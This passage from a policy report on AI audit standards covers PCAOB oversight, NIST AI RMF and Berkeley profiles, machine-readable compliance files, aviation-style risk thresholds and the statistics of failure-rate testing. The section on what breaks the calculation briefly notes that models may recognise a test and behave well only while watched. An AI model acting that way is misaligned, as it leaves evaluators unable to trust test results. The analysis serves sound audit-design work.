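EY credits its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, the auditors' trade body, also treats the lower rates as progress. George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, is sceptical in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). He calculates that the Big Four's combined rate would have been between 14% and 17% if their recent trend had continued, compared with the actual 8%.

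A firm has 30 days to challenge the findings in a draft report, and the board can remove them without the public knowing. In 2025 the board dated all four firms' reports on the same day. In 2026 the dates ran from 21 May to 22 July, and Kramer suspects that one or more firms persuaded the board to drop findings. He admits that this is speculation, and it is hard to disprove because the law keeps the process confidential.

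Jha's figures, published after Kramer wrote, only partly fit his suspicion. The rate at a group of smaller American firms that the PCAOB also inspects every year fell from 52% to 18%, so favours for the Big Four cannot explain the whole change. The rate at foreign firms in the global networks rose slightly, from 24% to 26%, which suggests that inspections did not simply become more lenient everywhere. Some of the improvement is probably real. In October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, said the board was still working out what had caused it.

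In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed that provision. Erica Williams, the chair, was forced out that July, and the SEC later replaced all but one of the members. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that disciplinary actions fell from 51 to 37 in 2025 and that fines halved to about $17.6 million. The board had completed most of those 37 cases before Williams left.

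The SEC cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362.1 million, and board members' pay by 42% (Deloitte, *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget*, 2026). For 2027 the board has asked for $350 million (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026). In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026). It has also proposed dropping a 2024 rule that would have required the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

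Logothetis wants inspectors to make more use of the firms' own assessments of which clients are risky. He told an advisory group that this could let the board inspect more audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). Relying more on those assessments would also give the firms some influence over which audits are inspected.

Congress protected the PCAOB from the accounting industry. Compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers fund the board, and the statute, published by GovInfo, directs any fines to scholarships for accounting students, so the board does not profit from fining firms. But the SEC appoints the board's members and approves its budget, and the protections against industry did little to shield it from a government that wanted to reduce its role. An AI oversight board with the same design would be just as exposed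 after an election.

### A board for AI audit methods

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that AI needs a permanent body to keep audit methods current. They call writing fixed standards harmful because it produces more and more inconsistent documents that soon go out of date. A company could then pass an outdated test and claim to be safe.

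Manheim and colleagues give several reasons why AI standards age quickly. Developers keep changing their products, and within a year ChatGPT gained a new underlying model and the ability to handle images. Larger models can also develop abilities that nobody predicted, so an auditor may have no test for them. People also find new uses for models that have not changed. In early 2023 programmers built AutoGPT, which linked several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. According to Manheim and colleagues, OpenAI had not anticipated this use in its evaluations of GPT-3.5. Other technology can also make an old model more dangerous. A model that writes code may pose little biological risk until better tools for designing organisms appear.

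The board that Manheim and colleagues propose would have auditors examine both the model itself and how the company collects data, trains the model and monitors it after release. It would promote a culture in which staff can raise safety concerns, and it would give a say to people harmed by AI systems, who rarely take part in writing standards. Manheim and colleagues also note that outside auditors in finance see confidential records without publishing them. Given that precedent, developers could hardly object that any serious audit would expose their trade secrets.

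Manheim and colleagues name the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) among their models, but the FASB writes the rules companies follow in preparing their accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's work on audit methods is closer to what they want. AI needs both kinds of standards, and the FASB's kind may be harder to write because it would have to define what test result is good enough. A board can tell auditors how many tests to run and how to record the results without deciding that.

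A permanent board does not guarantee speed either. Francine McKenna, who teaches at Montclair State University, told CFO Dive that the FASB moves very fast on subjects it favours, such as cryptocurrency, while its main standard on revenue took 14 years. The FASB has a quicker route for urgent questions, in which a task force of auditors, executives and financial analysts agrees on an answer and the board ratifies it. A similar process could work for AI, but it would need care, because the 3% test that Enron exploited came out of the task force's work on leases in the early 1990s.

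### Past sales and future harm

Accountants mostly record things that have already happened, so an auditor who doubts a sale can look for the payment, ask the customer or count the stock left in the warehouse. An AI auditor has to judge what a model might do next year, for users who may be trying to misuse it.

Every item in a company's accounts is also in dollars, so an auditor can add up the errors and judge whether the total would matter to an investor. There is no accepted way to add a leak of pupils' private messages to a small increase in the chance of a biological attack. An AI standard setter would therefore have to set separate limits for different harms or decide how much weight to give each one. The FASB never has to make such a choice, and accounting expertise would be little help with it.

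Accounts also contain many forecasts, which makes the contrast less sharp. A bank must estimate how many of its loans will go unpaid, and a company must judge whether a business it bought is still worth what it paid. Auditors check the method, data and assumptions behind such figures, and can compare earlier estimates with what happened later. Testing estimates is one of the weaker parts of their work. Poorly tested estimates were among the most common deficiencies at both BDO and Grant Thornton in 2025, and Enron's reported profits depended heavily on its own predictions.

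AI auditors could borrow these methods for frequent, minor harms. If a company predicts that its AI school tutor will give one harmful answer in ten thousand, it will soon have enough conversations to show whether it was right. A bank can likewise estimate loan losses because it has thousands of old loans to learn from. No such record exists for an AI-assisted attack that has never happened, so an auditor can check only the reasoning behind a prediction.

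Audits of internal controls transfer more easily to AI because they don't depend on a common unit of measurement. Such an audit cannot show that a model is safe, but it can establish with confidence that a developer lacks a basic procedure.

The accounting timetable would be much too slow for AI. Auditors sign off on a year's accounts after the year is over, and inspectors check the audit even later. In August 2026, the PCAOB published its findings on Deloitte's audits of 2024 accounts. By then, a developer that released a model every two months would have released about ten since the end of 2024.

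## AI Risk Management Framework profiles as audit criteria

AI auditors in the United States have no standard as settled as the FASB's rules, which accountants can use to check a company's revenue figure. The usual candidate for such a standard is a profile of the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). Because NIST wrote the framework as advice, an auditor who wants to use it has to turn that advice into requirements that a company can fail.

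### Functions, categories and subcategories

The core of the framework has four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets its policies on AI risk and makes people responsible for carrying them out. Under Map, it works out what a system is for, who will use it and what could go wrong. Measure covers testing and tracking risks, and Manage covers what the organisation does about them, including deciding whether to release the system. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), Govern applies to all of an organisation's work on AI risk, while the other functions can apply to a particular system at a particular stage of its life.

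NIST divides each function into categories and each category into subcategories, which briefly describe something an organisation should have done. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, an online summary, gives totals of 19 categories and 72 subcategories. A companion Playbook suggests ways to achieve the subcategories. Auditors would work mostly with subcategories, since a function such as Govern is too broad to mark as pass or fail.

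| Function | Example of a subcategory | Evidence an auditor might ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | 2.1: staff know who is responsible for which AI risks | Job descriptions, and interviews to see whether staff agree with them |
| Map | 1.5: the organisation has decided how much risk it will tolerate and written it down | A signed and dated document |
| Measure | 1.1: the organisation has chosen ways to measure its most serious risks and listed any it will not or cannot measure | The test plan and the list |
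| Manage | 2.4: named people can override, disconnect or shut down a system that isn't working as intended | A drill in which they do so |

The signed document under Map could accept any level of risk and still satisfy the subcategory.

A profile selects the subcategories that matter most for a given use and adds detail. In the *NIST AI RMF Profile Template* from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, a profile is identified as either "current", describing a system's risks and the measures already in use against them, or "target", describing what the organisation is aiming for. An audit needs both. The target profile supplies the criteria, and the current profile is the company's account of itself. The auditor checks whether that account is true and where the measures it describes fall short of the target, but a company that writes both profiles can close the gap by lowering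 the target.

### What the generative AI profile adds

In July 2024, NIST released a profile for generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text, images and code. It covers 12 risks, from serious dangers such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to more ordinary problems such as copyright infringement and "confabulation", the profile's word for false statements that a model presents as fact.

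The profile's suggested actions are more specific than the framework's subcategories. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, a separate document usually known as the Berkeley profile, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) selected the actions they considered most valuable. A company should sort its systems into tiers by risk and set minimum thresholds a system must meet before anyone approves its release. It should plan regular checks of whether the model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and decide in advance how it would halt a system that poses an unacceptable risk. It should also keep an inventory of the underlying model and version that each product uses. Before retiring a system, the company should consider whether users have become emotionally attached to it.

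An auditor could check a good deal with this list. For the school tutor, the inventory would show whether the model in use is the version named on the certificate, and dated records would show whether the company set its threshold before or after it saw the test results, though the company would still choose the threshold.

### The revision and the unfinished profiles

NIST is revising the framework. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In August 2026 NIST still described the revision as in progress, so an auditor would use the 2023 version.

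The planned deletions show a risk of using a government framework as an audit standard. The 12 risks in the generative AI profile include harmful bias, environmental impacts and "information integrity", which overlap with subjects the White House wants removed from the main framework. If NIST edited the profile in the same way, companies could stop reporting on risks their products still posed. The PCAOB's recent troubles also followed a change of government, but editing the framework would change the audit criteria themselves.

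A profile for critical infrastructure, such as power, water and transport, is at an early stage. Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced it for NIST in April in a short *Concept Note* and asked industry and others for information. At the end of September, *Super intelligence* (2017), NIST's regularly updated page on its AI work, still listed the profile as a concept note. The page has this title because NIST is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications under an executive order of 29 September 2026.

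Sheh and Stanley want infrastructure operators to have AI that behaves predictably, resists attack and fails safely. One of their examples is a system that responds to bad conditions by gradually doing less and alerting its human supervisors. They promise "measurable steps" but set no limits on error or harm. Their most practical idea is that the profile should help operators explain their requirements to suppliers. A utility could then write those requirements into a purchase contract, which would give the voluntary profile some legal force between the utility and its supplier.

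NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began a standards initiative for AI agents in February 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the initiative's three aims as industry-led standards, openly developed protocols and research into agents' security and identity. These would help an auditor establish which agent took an action and on whose authority, but none addresses how much harm is acceptable. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published a 67-page profile for agents, also in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026).

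NIST has made more progress on testing. Its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which was open for comment until October, sets out a method for designing tests. An organisation decides what it wants to know about a system and then assembles a series of "events", as in an athletics competition. A utility might include a simulated storm. Because the method is meant to be customisable, the organisation again decides what counts as a good result.

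### The Berkeley profile

Barrett and colleagues wrote their profile mainly for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The first edition, in 2023, drew on comments from more than 100 people in companies, universities, government and advocacy groups. The January 2025 edition covers models a developer uses only internally as well as those it sells. It leaves out most narrow, stand-alone systems and doesn't try to give all the guidance a particular industry needs.

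From the framework's subcategories, Barrett and colleagues drew nine priorities, which they regard as the minimum for anyone using the profile. The developer should:

1. go through the other eight steps before each major decision to develop or release a model (Manage 1.1);
2. take on the risk work for which it has more information or ability than other companies in the supply chain (Govern 2.1);
3. set thresholds that rule out unacceptable risks (Map 1.5);
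4. identify how people might use or misuse the model, and with what effects (Map 1.1);
5. ask whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by failing in many important places at once (Map 5.1);
6. have "red teams" attack the model to find its weaknesses and dangerous abilities (Measure 1.1);
7. keep track of serious risks that nobody can yet measure (Measure 1.1 and 3.2);
8. reduce risk with measures such as independent audits and gradual increases in scale (Manage 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4);
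9. tell regulators, customers and others affected what could go wrong (Govern 4.2).

Nine steps are much easier to audit than 72 subcategories. The second step, which divides responsibility between companies, is especially useful because companies tend to blame one another. Barrett and colleagues make the developer of a general-purpose model responsible for testing it for dangerous abilities, because the developer has the model and the training data. The company that builds a product on the model is responsible for the setting in which people use it, and reports serious faults back to the developer. If the school tutor gave a child dangerous advice, an auditor could check whether each company had done the work assigned to it.

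Other steps give the developer a lot of discretion. A two-person red team working for an afternoon would literally satisfy the sixth step, and the eighth gives independent audits as an example of a control that a developer might use "as appropriate". An auditor would need a further document specifying the red team's size, working time and access.

Barrett and colleagues quote the AI RMF's passage on unacceptable risk. According to NIST, an organisation should safely stop developing and using an AI system if significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening or the system poses a catastrophic risk, and should not resume until it can keep the danger under control. This is stricter than many readers would expect from voluntary guidance, but it is hard to apply. By the time severe harm is happening, certification has already failed to protect someone. And if any chance of catastrophe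 counts as a catastrophic risk, hardly any frontier developer could continue. In practice, each company decides how likely a catastrophe has to be before the rule applies.

A developer can't recall a model once anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In the profile, Barrett and colleagues therefore also advise releasing such a model first in a form that the developer controls, and publishing the weights only after enough time has passed without serious problems. An auditor could check that a controlled release took place, but would need a specific length of time to judge whether it lasted long enough.

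The Berkeley group also applied the nine steps in its guidance to GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, as Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2023) reported in *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* They rated how well each developer had carried out each step as high, medium or low, or as "unclear" when they couldn't find enough information. They relied entirely on public documents and judged the models after release, whereas a developer would follow the steps while building a model. They repeated the exercise on newer models for the 2025 edition.

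Barrett and colleagues claim only that these trials illustrate what the steps mean for real systems. Auditors can also learn from them why access matters. An outside reader who has only public documents needs an "unclear" rating, because they can't always tell whether a company skipped a step or took it without saying so. The other ratings describe the developer's effort, so a developer could earn a "high" for thorough red-teaming and still release a model in which the red team had found something alarming.

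### One requirement for a power grid

Suppose a utility buys an AI system to recommend which switches the utility's control room should open or close to reroute electricity, for example when a storm brings down a line. A bad recommendation could send power into a line a crew is working on, or overload the lines still in service and start a blackout.

An operator approves each step, as with the data-centre system from Qcells that UL Solutions certified. This gives some protection, but operators make mistakes, especially when recommendations arrive quickly during a storm. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing*, a paper on AI in American infrastructure, that AI will gradually displace workers and leave fewer chances for anyone to step in. It would be sensible to count a dangerous recommendation as a failure once it reaches the operator's screen, even if the operator catches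 it.

Manage 2.4 calls for a way to override or shut down an AI system that produces results outside its intended use. To satisfy it, the utility could install a separate safety check that uses fixed rules to hold back any recommendation that would overload a line or energise one on the repair list. It could also give the shift supervisor a way to turn off the whole system. An auditable requirement might read as follows.

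| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The system recommends a step that would energise a line under repair or overload a line in service |
| Metric | Dangerous recommendations that reach the operator's screen, as a share of all recommendations that reach it |
| Limit | No more than p |
| Test method | The auditor replays past switching requests in a simulator, with extra storms and equipment failures that the supplier has not seen. Switching engineers from outside both companies judge the recommendations. Partway through, the supervisor turns the system off and the operators finish without it |
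| Evidence | The recommendations, including those the safety check held back; the engineers' judgements; the simulator settings; the versions of the model and the safety check |
| Responsible person | The utility's head of grid operations, who signs the result and has authority to take the system out of service |
| Retest trigger | A new version of the model or safety check, a major change to the grid, or any dangerous recommendation that reaches an operator in real use; otherwise once a year |

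The metric in the table reflects both the AI's errors and the safety check's errors. If the auditor measured only the percentage of dangerous recommendations that the check stops, the result would not reflect how many the AI makes. A check that stops 99% lets through one dangerous recommendation if the AI makes a hundred, and a hundred if it makes ten thousand.

A supplier could game the metric by having the system make many trivial recommendations to dilute the dangerous ones. Enron similarly structured its partnerships to meet a simple numerical test. To prevent such dilution, the auditor should choose the mix of situations and exclude recommendations that no operator would need. The metric also counts a brief overload and a threat to a worker's life as one failure each, and a careful standard setter would probably give them separate limits.

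The safety check relies on the utility's records. If a crew starts work on a line and nobody adds it to the repair list, both the AI and the check will treat the line as safe to energise. Replaying old requests in a simulator would not reveal the error, because the simulator would probably rely on the same list. So the auditor should compare a sample of entries with what crews were actually doing on those days.

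The retest triggers follow from ideas already in the profiles. Sheh and Stanley want operators to watch for changes in the surroundings that take a system outside the conditions in which it was verified, and a new substation could be such a change. Barrett and colleagues advise developers to review possible uses and misuses at planned milestones or at least once a year, whichever comes first. If the supplier built its system on a general-purpose model, their division of responsibility would also require the model's developer to warn the supplier about known weaknesses. The utility would still have to sign for the system as it runs on its own grid.

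Choosing p and working out how many test cases the auditor needs to check it are separate statistical and political problems. But the table is complete enough to show the limits of the framework's guidance. The idea of an override comes from Manage 2.4. An engineer could work out most of the other entries, but not the value of p.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Under Map 1.5, the utility may set p itself. One utility could accept one dangerous recommendation in a thousand, while another accepts only one in ten million. If each recorded its limit and stayed within it, both would have followed the framework, even though the first could give its operators dangerous advice 10,000 times as often. An auditor could truthfully report that both had met their targets.

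NIST has reasons for leaving the choice open. It wrote the framework for organisations of every size and sector, and a limit that suits a power grid would not suit a program that recommends films. NIST also says that testing requirements vary so much between uses that organisations need to design their own assessments. The NTIA's doubt about letting technical bodies settle questions of value applies to NIST as well. A limit that NIST adopted too early could also stay in use long after engineers had learned it was wrong.

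The industry likes this approach. TechNet (2025), an association of technology executives whose members include many leading AI developers, commented on NIST's plans for a testing standard and praised the agency for helping companies design suitable tests "rather than mandating prescriptive" methods. Its support is unsurprising, since its members would have to obey any stricter rules, but it is right that a fixed list of tests would work badly for both a grid and a chatbot. This argument concerns test methods and does not settle who should set limits. A standard setter could let every utility choose its own simulator and still hold all of them to the same p.

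The main argument against letting the company set the limit is that other people bear much of the harm. The utility saves on staff when it relies on its AI system, but its customers lose electricity if the system fails. Competition makes this worse, since a company that sets itself a strict limit may have to delay a product while a rival with a looser one goes ahead. In 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and then took him back, Barrett and colleagues said the episode showed how fragile voluntary commitments are when they depend on executives' support. They wanted compulsory standards with criteria for unacceptable risk, and regulators with enough power and money to enforce them.

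There is also some evidence that developers have not used their freedom well. In its *AI Safety Index* (2025), the Future of Life Institute judged that even the best-performing companies lacked independent oversight and credible long-term plans for managing risk. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its evidence stops in November 2025, before Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators. Its finding is about missing safeguards in general, so it doesn't prove that companies set their risk limits too high, but it weakens the assumption that they would set them well if left alone.

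The case for an outside limit is strongest where the people at risk have no say and the harm can be measured, as with the grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which already approves compulsory reliability rules for American power companies, would be a natural body to set p or to approve a figure proposed by someone else. The film recommender's maker can set its own limit. General-purpose models are harder, because the possible harm is very large and nobody knows how to express most of it as a rate. Even there, a regulator could require each developer to publish its tolerance and its reasons before testing begins. This would not ensure that the tolerance was a good one, but it would prevent the developer from changing it after seeing the results.

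### Writing the criteria for a computer

In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) propose recording such limits, and the reasons for them, in a file that software can check. They complain that companies usually prepare evidence for auditors by hand, in reports and slides with no connection to the code that trains the model. By the time an auditor asks for it, the evidence may be six months old.

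Cilla Ugarte and colleagues propose extending the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), a format NIST developed for recording security requirements and the results of checks. The US government already requires OSCAL in FedRAMP, its programme for approving cloud services. The extension adds 16 fields for AI. Some describe the test, such as the metric, the threshold and the stage of the system's life at which it applies. Others link the test to the risk and company policy that led to it. Three directly address the gap in the AI RMF by recording the reason for the threshold, the remaining risk the company accepts and whom it consulted.

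A compliance officer writes the requirements into a file, and a developer adds a few lines to the program that trains the model. The software calculates each metric, compares it with the threshold and saves the result, along with digital fingerprints of the data and the finished model. An auditor could use those fingerprints to confirm that the model in use is the one that passed. When a check fails, the software opens an item for someone to fix. Depending on the setting, it also records the failure silently, issues a warning or stops the program.

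Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tried this on a medical imaging system and on a simple credit-scoring model, which they trained on public records of 1,000 German loan applicants. Before training, the data failed one of the credit model's five checks, a comparison between age groups that produced a ratio of 0.286 when the minimum was 0.50. The file could have stopped the training at that point, but the researchers continued and adjusted the data to treat men and women more equally. The resulting model was 79.5% accurate and gave the two sexes almost the same rate of favourable predictions. The age problem remained, and the software listed it as unresolved.

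The trial shows that the software can produce the records, but it is much weaker evidence that the records would be correct. The comparison between men and women in the original data passed with a ratio of 0.818, against a minimum of 0.80. But Cilla Ugarte and colleagues also report underlying rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, which give a failing ratio of 0.787. A file marked "pass" might discourage anyone from checking, but an auditor would have to find out which ratio was correct.

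The links to the AI RMF need checking as well. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues match the examination of data for bias to Measure 2.6, which covers safety, instead of Measure 2.11, which covers bias. They also match human oversight to Govern 6.3, which does not exist. These errors are minor in a research paper and easy to correct, but software that only checks whether a field is filled in would accept them.

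The field for justifying a threshold is probably the most valuable part of the design, and also the easiest to fill in badly. The 0.80 figure comes from the "four-fifths rule", which American regulators use to spot possible discrimination in hiring. It is not obvious that a hiring rule suits lending, or why the minimum for age should be so much lower than the one for sex. A written reason at least gives an auditor something to dispute. The lead author works for Venturalítica, the company behind the software, so it would help if an independent group tried the format on a system whose developer was reluctant to see it fail.

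The grid requirement would fit quite easily into such a file. The utility would enter p in the threshold field and would have to cite a source for it in the justification field. If no regulator had set a limit, the utility could cite only its own judgement, and anyone with access to the file would see that. The response to a failure would need more thought. Stopping a training run delays the developer, but cutting off a switching system during a storm could itself be dangerous, so the file would have to state how the operators would carry on without it.

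## Setting a numerical risk threshold and testing against it

The utility's switching system still has no value for p, the share of its recommendations that are allowed to be dangerous. Aviation regulators chose a comparable number decades ago, using a short argument.

### One in a billion flight hours

*AMJ25.1309 Change15*, a European advisory text, bases its risk limit on the accident record. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of these. It seemed reasonable that new designs should do no worse, so the limit for all system faults together became one serious accident per ten million flight hours. But engineers could not check a design against that total until they had analysed every system on the aircraft. The text therefore "arbitrarily" assumes that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures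 that would prevent it from flying on and landing safely. Dividing the total equally among them gives each a limit of one occurrence per billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the same figure from different accident data. It counts four accidents from system faults in every ten million hours and describes the limit of one accident as a deliberate improvement. The number therefore combines accident statistics, a desired improvement and a convenient guess. An aircraft with 500 such failures could meet the limit for each one and still have five times the intended accident rate. The number has still been useful because every manufacturer has to design to it.

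A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so manufacturers can't prove compliance by flying. The training company Sassofia (2024) explains that an "extremely improbable" failure is one that nobody expects during the whole operating life of all aircraft of a type. The American rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable and doesn't allow any single failure to cause one. In *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told engineers to assume further failures on the same flight, including hidden ones, unless they could show that the combination was extremely improbable.

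Engineers test the parts and calculate the risk for the whole. Suppose an aircraft has two flight computers, and each has a 1 in 50,000 chance of failing in any hour. A laboratory can measure a rate like that in a few months by running many computers at once. If the two fail independently, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 1 in 2.5 billion, which meets the limit. But if both draw power from a single supply that fails once in ten million hours, the aircraft misses the limit by a factor of 100. Engineers therefore spend much of their time looking for shared causes of failure. The FAA's current guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, has a section on how to justify assumptions and data.

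Software doesn't wear out, so aviation relies on a strict development process for it instead of a measured failure rate. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that no commercial crash has resulted from a failure in software developed under the aviation standard, DO-178, but its source for this dates from 2011, before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. In those crashes, flight-control software acting on a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. The software did what its specification required, but Boeing had underestimated how dangerous that could be, and a low calculated probability doesn't protect against that kind of mistake in the analysis.

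Nuclear regulators also depend on analysis. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes two American limits. Reactor accidents may add no more than 0.1% to certain other risks of death that the public faces, and a reactor design must be expected to suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. The first limit is easier to debate than a bare probability because it compares the risk with ones people already live with. For the second, engineers estimate the rate of core damage by tracing how pumps, valves and operators could fail in sequence.

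AI developers can copy only part of this. A neural network does not divide into parts with known failure rates, and two copies of the same model will usually make the same mistake. The grid system is a partial exception because its fixed-rule safety check works differently from the AI. If one in 100 of the AI's recommendations were dangerous and the check missed one in 1,000 of those, one in 100,000 recommendations would be dangerous and get through. However, an error in the utility's repair list could make both the AI and the check fail, much as losing a shared power supply could shut down two flight computers.

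### How many trials without a failure

An auditor who cannot calculate a failure rate from the parts has to test the whole system. Suppose that a regulator sets p for the grid at 1 in 10,000, a figure chosen here only to show the arithmetic. If the system's true failure rate were exactly p, it would have a chance of 1 − p of getting through one trial safely and (1 − p)ⁿ of getting through n trials in a row. The auditor wants enough trials to make that chance no greater than some small value α:

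(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p). For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and the minimum n is 29,956 trials, or about 30,000. When p is small, 3/p is a good approximation at this confidence level.

A 95% confidence level means that a system whose true rate is at or above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that a system that passes has a 95% chance of being safe, because that probability also depends on how many bad systems suppliers submit.

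If the auditor is willing to accept one failure, the condition becomes

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ α

and the number of trials rises to about 47,400. The extra trials help a good supplier. Even a system ten times safer than the limit has roughly a one in four chance of an unlucky failure during 30,000 trials.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a system ten times safer than the limit passes |
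|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 30,000 | 74% |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 92% |
| 2 | about 63,000 | 97% |

The auditor has to choose a row before the test starts. If the plan was for 30,000 trials and the auditor carries on to 47,400 after seeing one failure, the supplier gets a second chance, and a system exactly at the limit would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

If a switching engineer needs five minutes to judge each recommendation, judging 30,000 takes 2,500 hours, which is more than a year's work for one person. A utility could afford that. A limit of one in ten million would require 30 million trials and 2.5 million hours, so the auditor would have to use software for most of the judging and then measure how often it was wrong.

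Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years. Injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate was no worse. Injuries are therefore a practical early measure, but a car that avoids minor collisions may still have a rare fault that kills.

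### What breaks the calculation

All of this assumes that the auditor is testing one unchanging system. Testing has to start over with each new version, and a carmaker would release many versions during 12.5 years of driving. An engineer can argue that earlier results still apply because an update did not affect the braking, but then the evidence is partly an argument, as in a UL 4600 safety case. Rerunning the old trials takes little work if a computer can score them, but the results become less informative each time because the developer learns which cases to prepare for.

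The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. If an auditor took 30,000 switching requests from only 30 storms, many would repeat the same problem, and together they could provide little more evidence than 30 trials. Levy and Perl cite research by Stanovsky and colleagues in which small changes in the format of harmful requests made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time. A test that puts each request in a single form could miss most of these switches. Wasil and colleagues add that models can sometimes recognise a test, so they may behave well during it but not afterwards.

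The calculation also doesn't hold for deliberate attacks, because attackers don't choose their inputs at random. Even if they did, the same formula shows that with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a program making 30,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. A skilled attacker needs far fewer attempts and can reuse whatever works. A failure rate is therefore a reasonable thing to certify for ordinary mistakes, but for deliberate misuse an auditor would do better to measure how much time and skill an expert team needs to defeat the safeguards.

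### A certificate for a system nobody can see inside

Levy and Perl propose a statistical certificate for neural networks that requires no access to their internal workings. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure rate, δ, and the range of disturbances, ε, that the system must handle. For the camera in a car's emergency braking system, ε could include glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise from an ageing sensor. The developer must then show that the failure rate across this range is no higher than δ.

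The test relies on two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which Levy helped develop. RoMA makes many slightly altered copies of a picture, for example of a pedestrian, and records the network's confidence in its strongest wrong answer for each copy. If those scores follow a bell curve, sometimes after a mathematical adjustment, RoMA uses the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would be strong enough to count as a failure. This lets it estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear among the copies. gRoMA repeats the process on a random set of pictures, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

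RoMA did well in earlier trials that Levy and Perl describe. On small collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, its estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1%, and it took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. In a trial with spelling errors in text, it estimated that a language model would handle them 94.44% and 93.94% of the time; the true figures were 94.61% and 93.84%. These are good results for systems that fail several times in a hundred, but they help little in judging a limit of one in a billion, because an error of even a tenth of a percentage point is a million times the limit.

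Levy and Perl borrow that limit from aviation for their braking example. They divide it into smaller limits for glare, scratches and noise, weighting each hazard by how often drivers would meet it. A regulator could sensibly copy this step, because it shows which hazards account for most of the allowed risk. But the example contains no measured failure rate, so it illustrates a procedure without showing that any braking system could pass.

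The margin for sampling error would make passing very hard. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general rule about averages, and even if the test finds no failures at all, it calls for at least

n = ln(1/α) / (2δ²)

pictures. At 99% confidence and a limit of one in a billion, that comes to about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. A computer that checked a million pictures a second would take some 73,000 years. For the grid's limit of 1 in 10,000, at 95% confidence, the same formula gives about 150 million cases instead of the 30,000 that direct testing needs. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and may keep safe systems off the market, but at strict limits the problem is bad enough that they would need a different formula.

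The test also begins with pictures the network has classified correctly, so a pedestrian it misses on a clear day doesn't count against it. The limit is set per hour of driving, but the test produces a rate per picture. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour, so an auditor would have to work out how many misread pictures it takes to make the brakes fail.

Levy and Perl acknowledge that their certificate does not cover attackers, unfair treatment or conditions outside ε. When the scores do not follow a bell curve, as often happens with spelling errors, they suggest certifying a narrower range in which the scores do and marking the rest as uncertified. A chatbot could then hold a certificate for reworded questions but not for misspelled ones, and a buyer would have to notice the difference. The best part of the proposal is that the authority publishes δ and ε first,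 so anyone can repeat the test later and challenge the certificate.

### Limits on harm and limits on ability

These methods work only when an auditor can count failures. Nobody can run 30,000 trials of an engineered epidemic, so a standard setter has to decide whether to limit the risk or the capabilities that might lead to it. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) compares the two. A limit on risk might cap how much an AI system may raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage, while a limit on capabilities might rule out any model that can break into a well-defended company network unaided.

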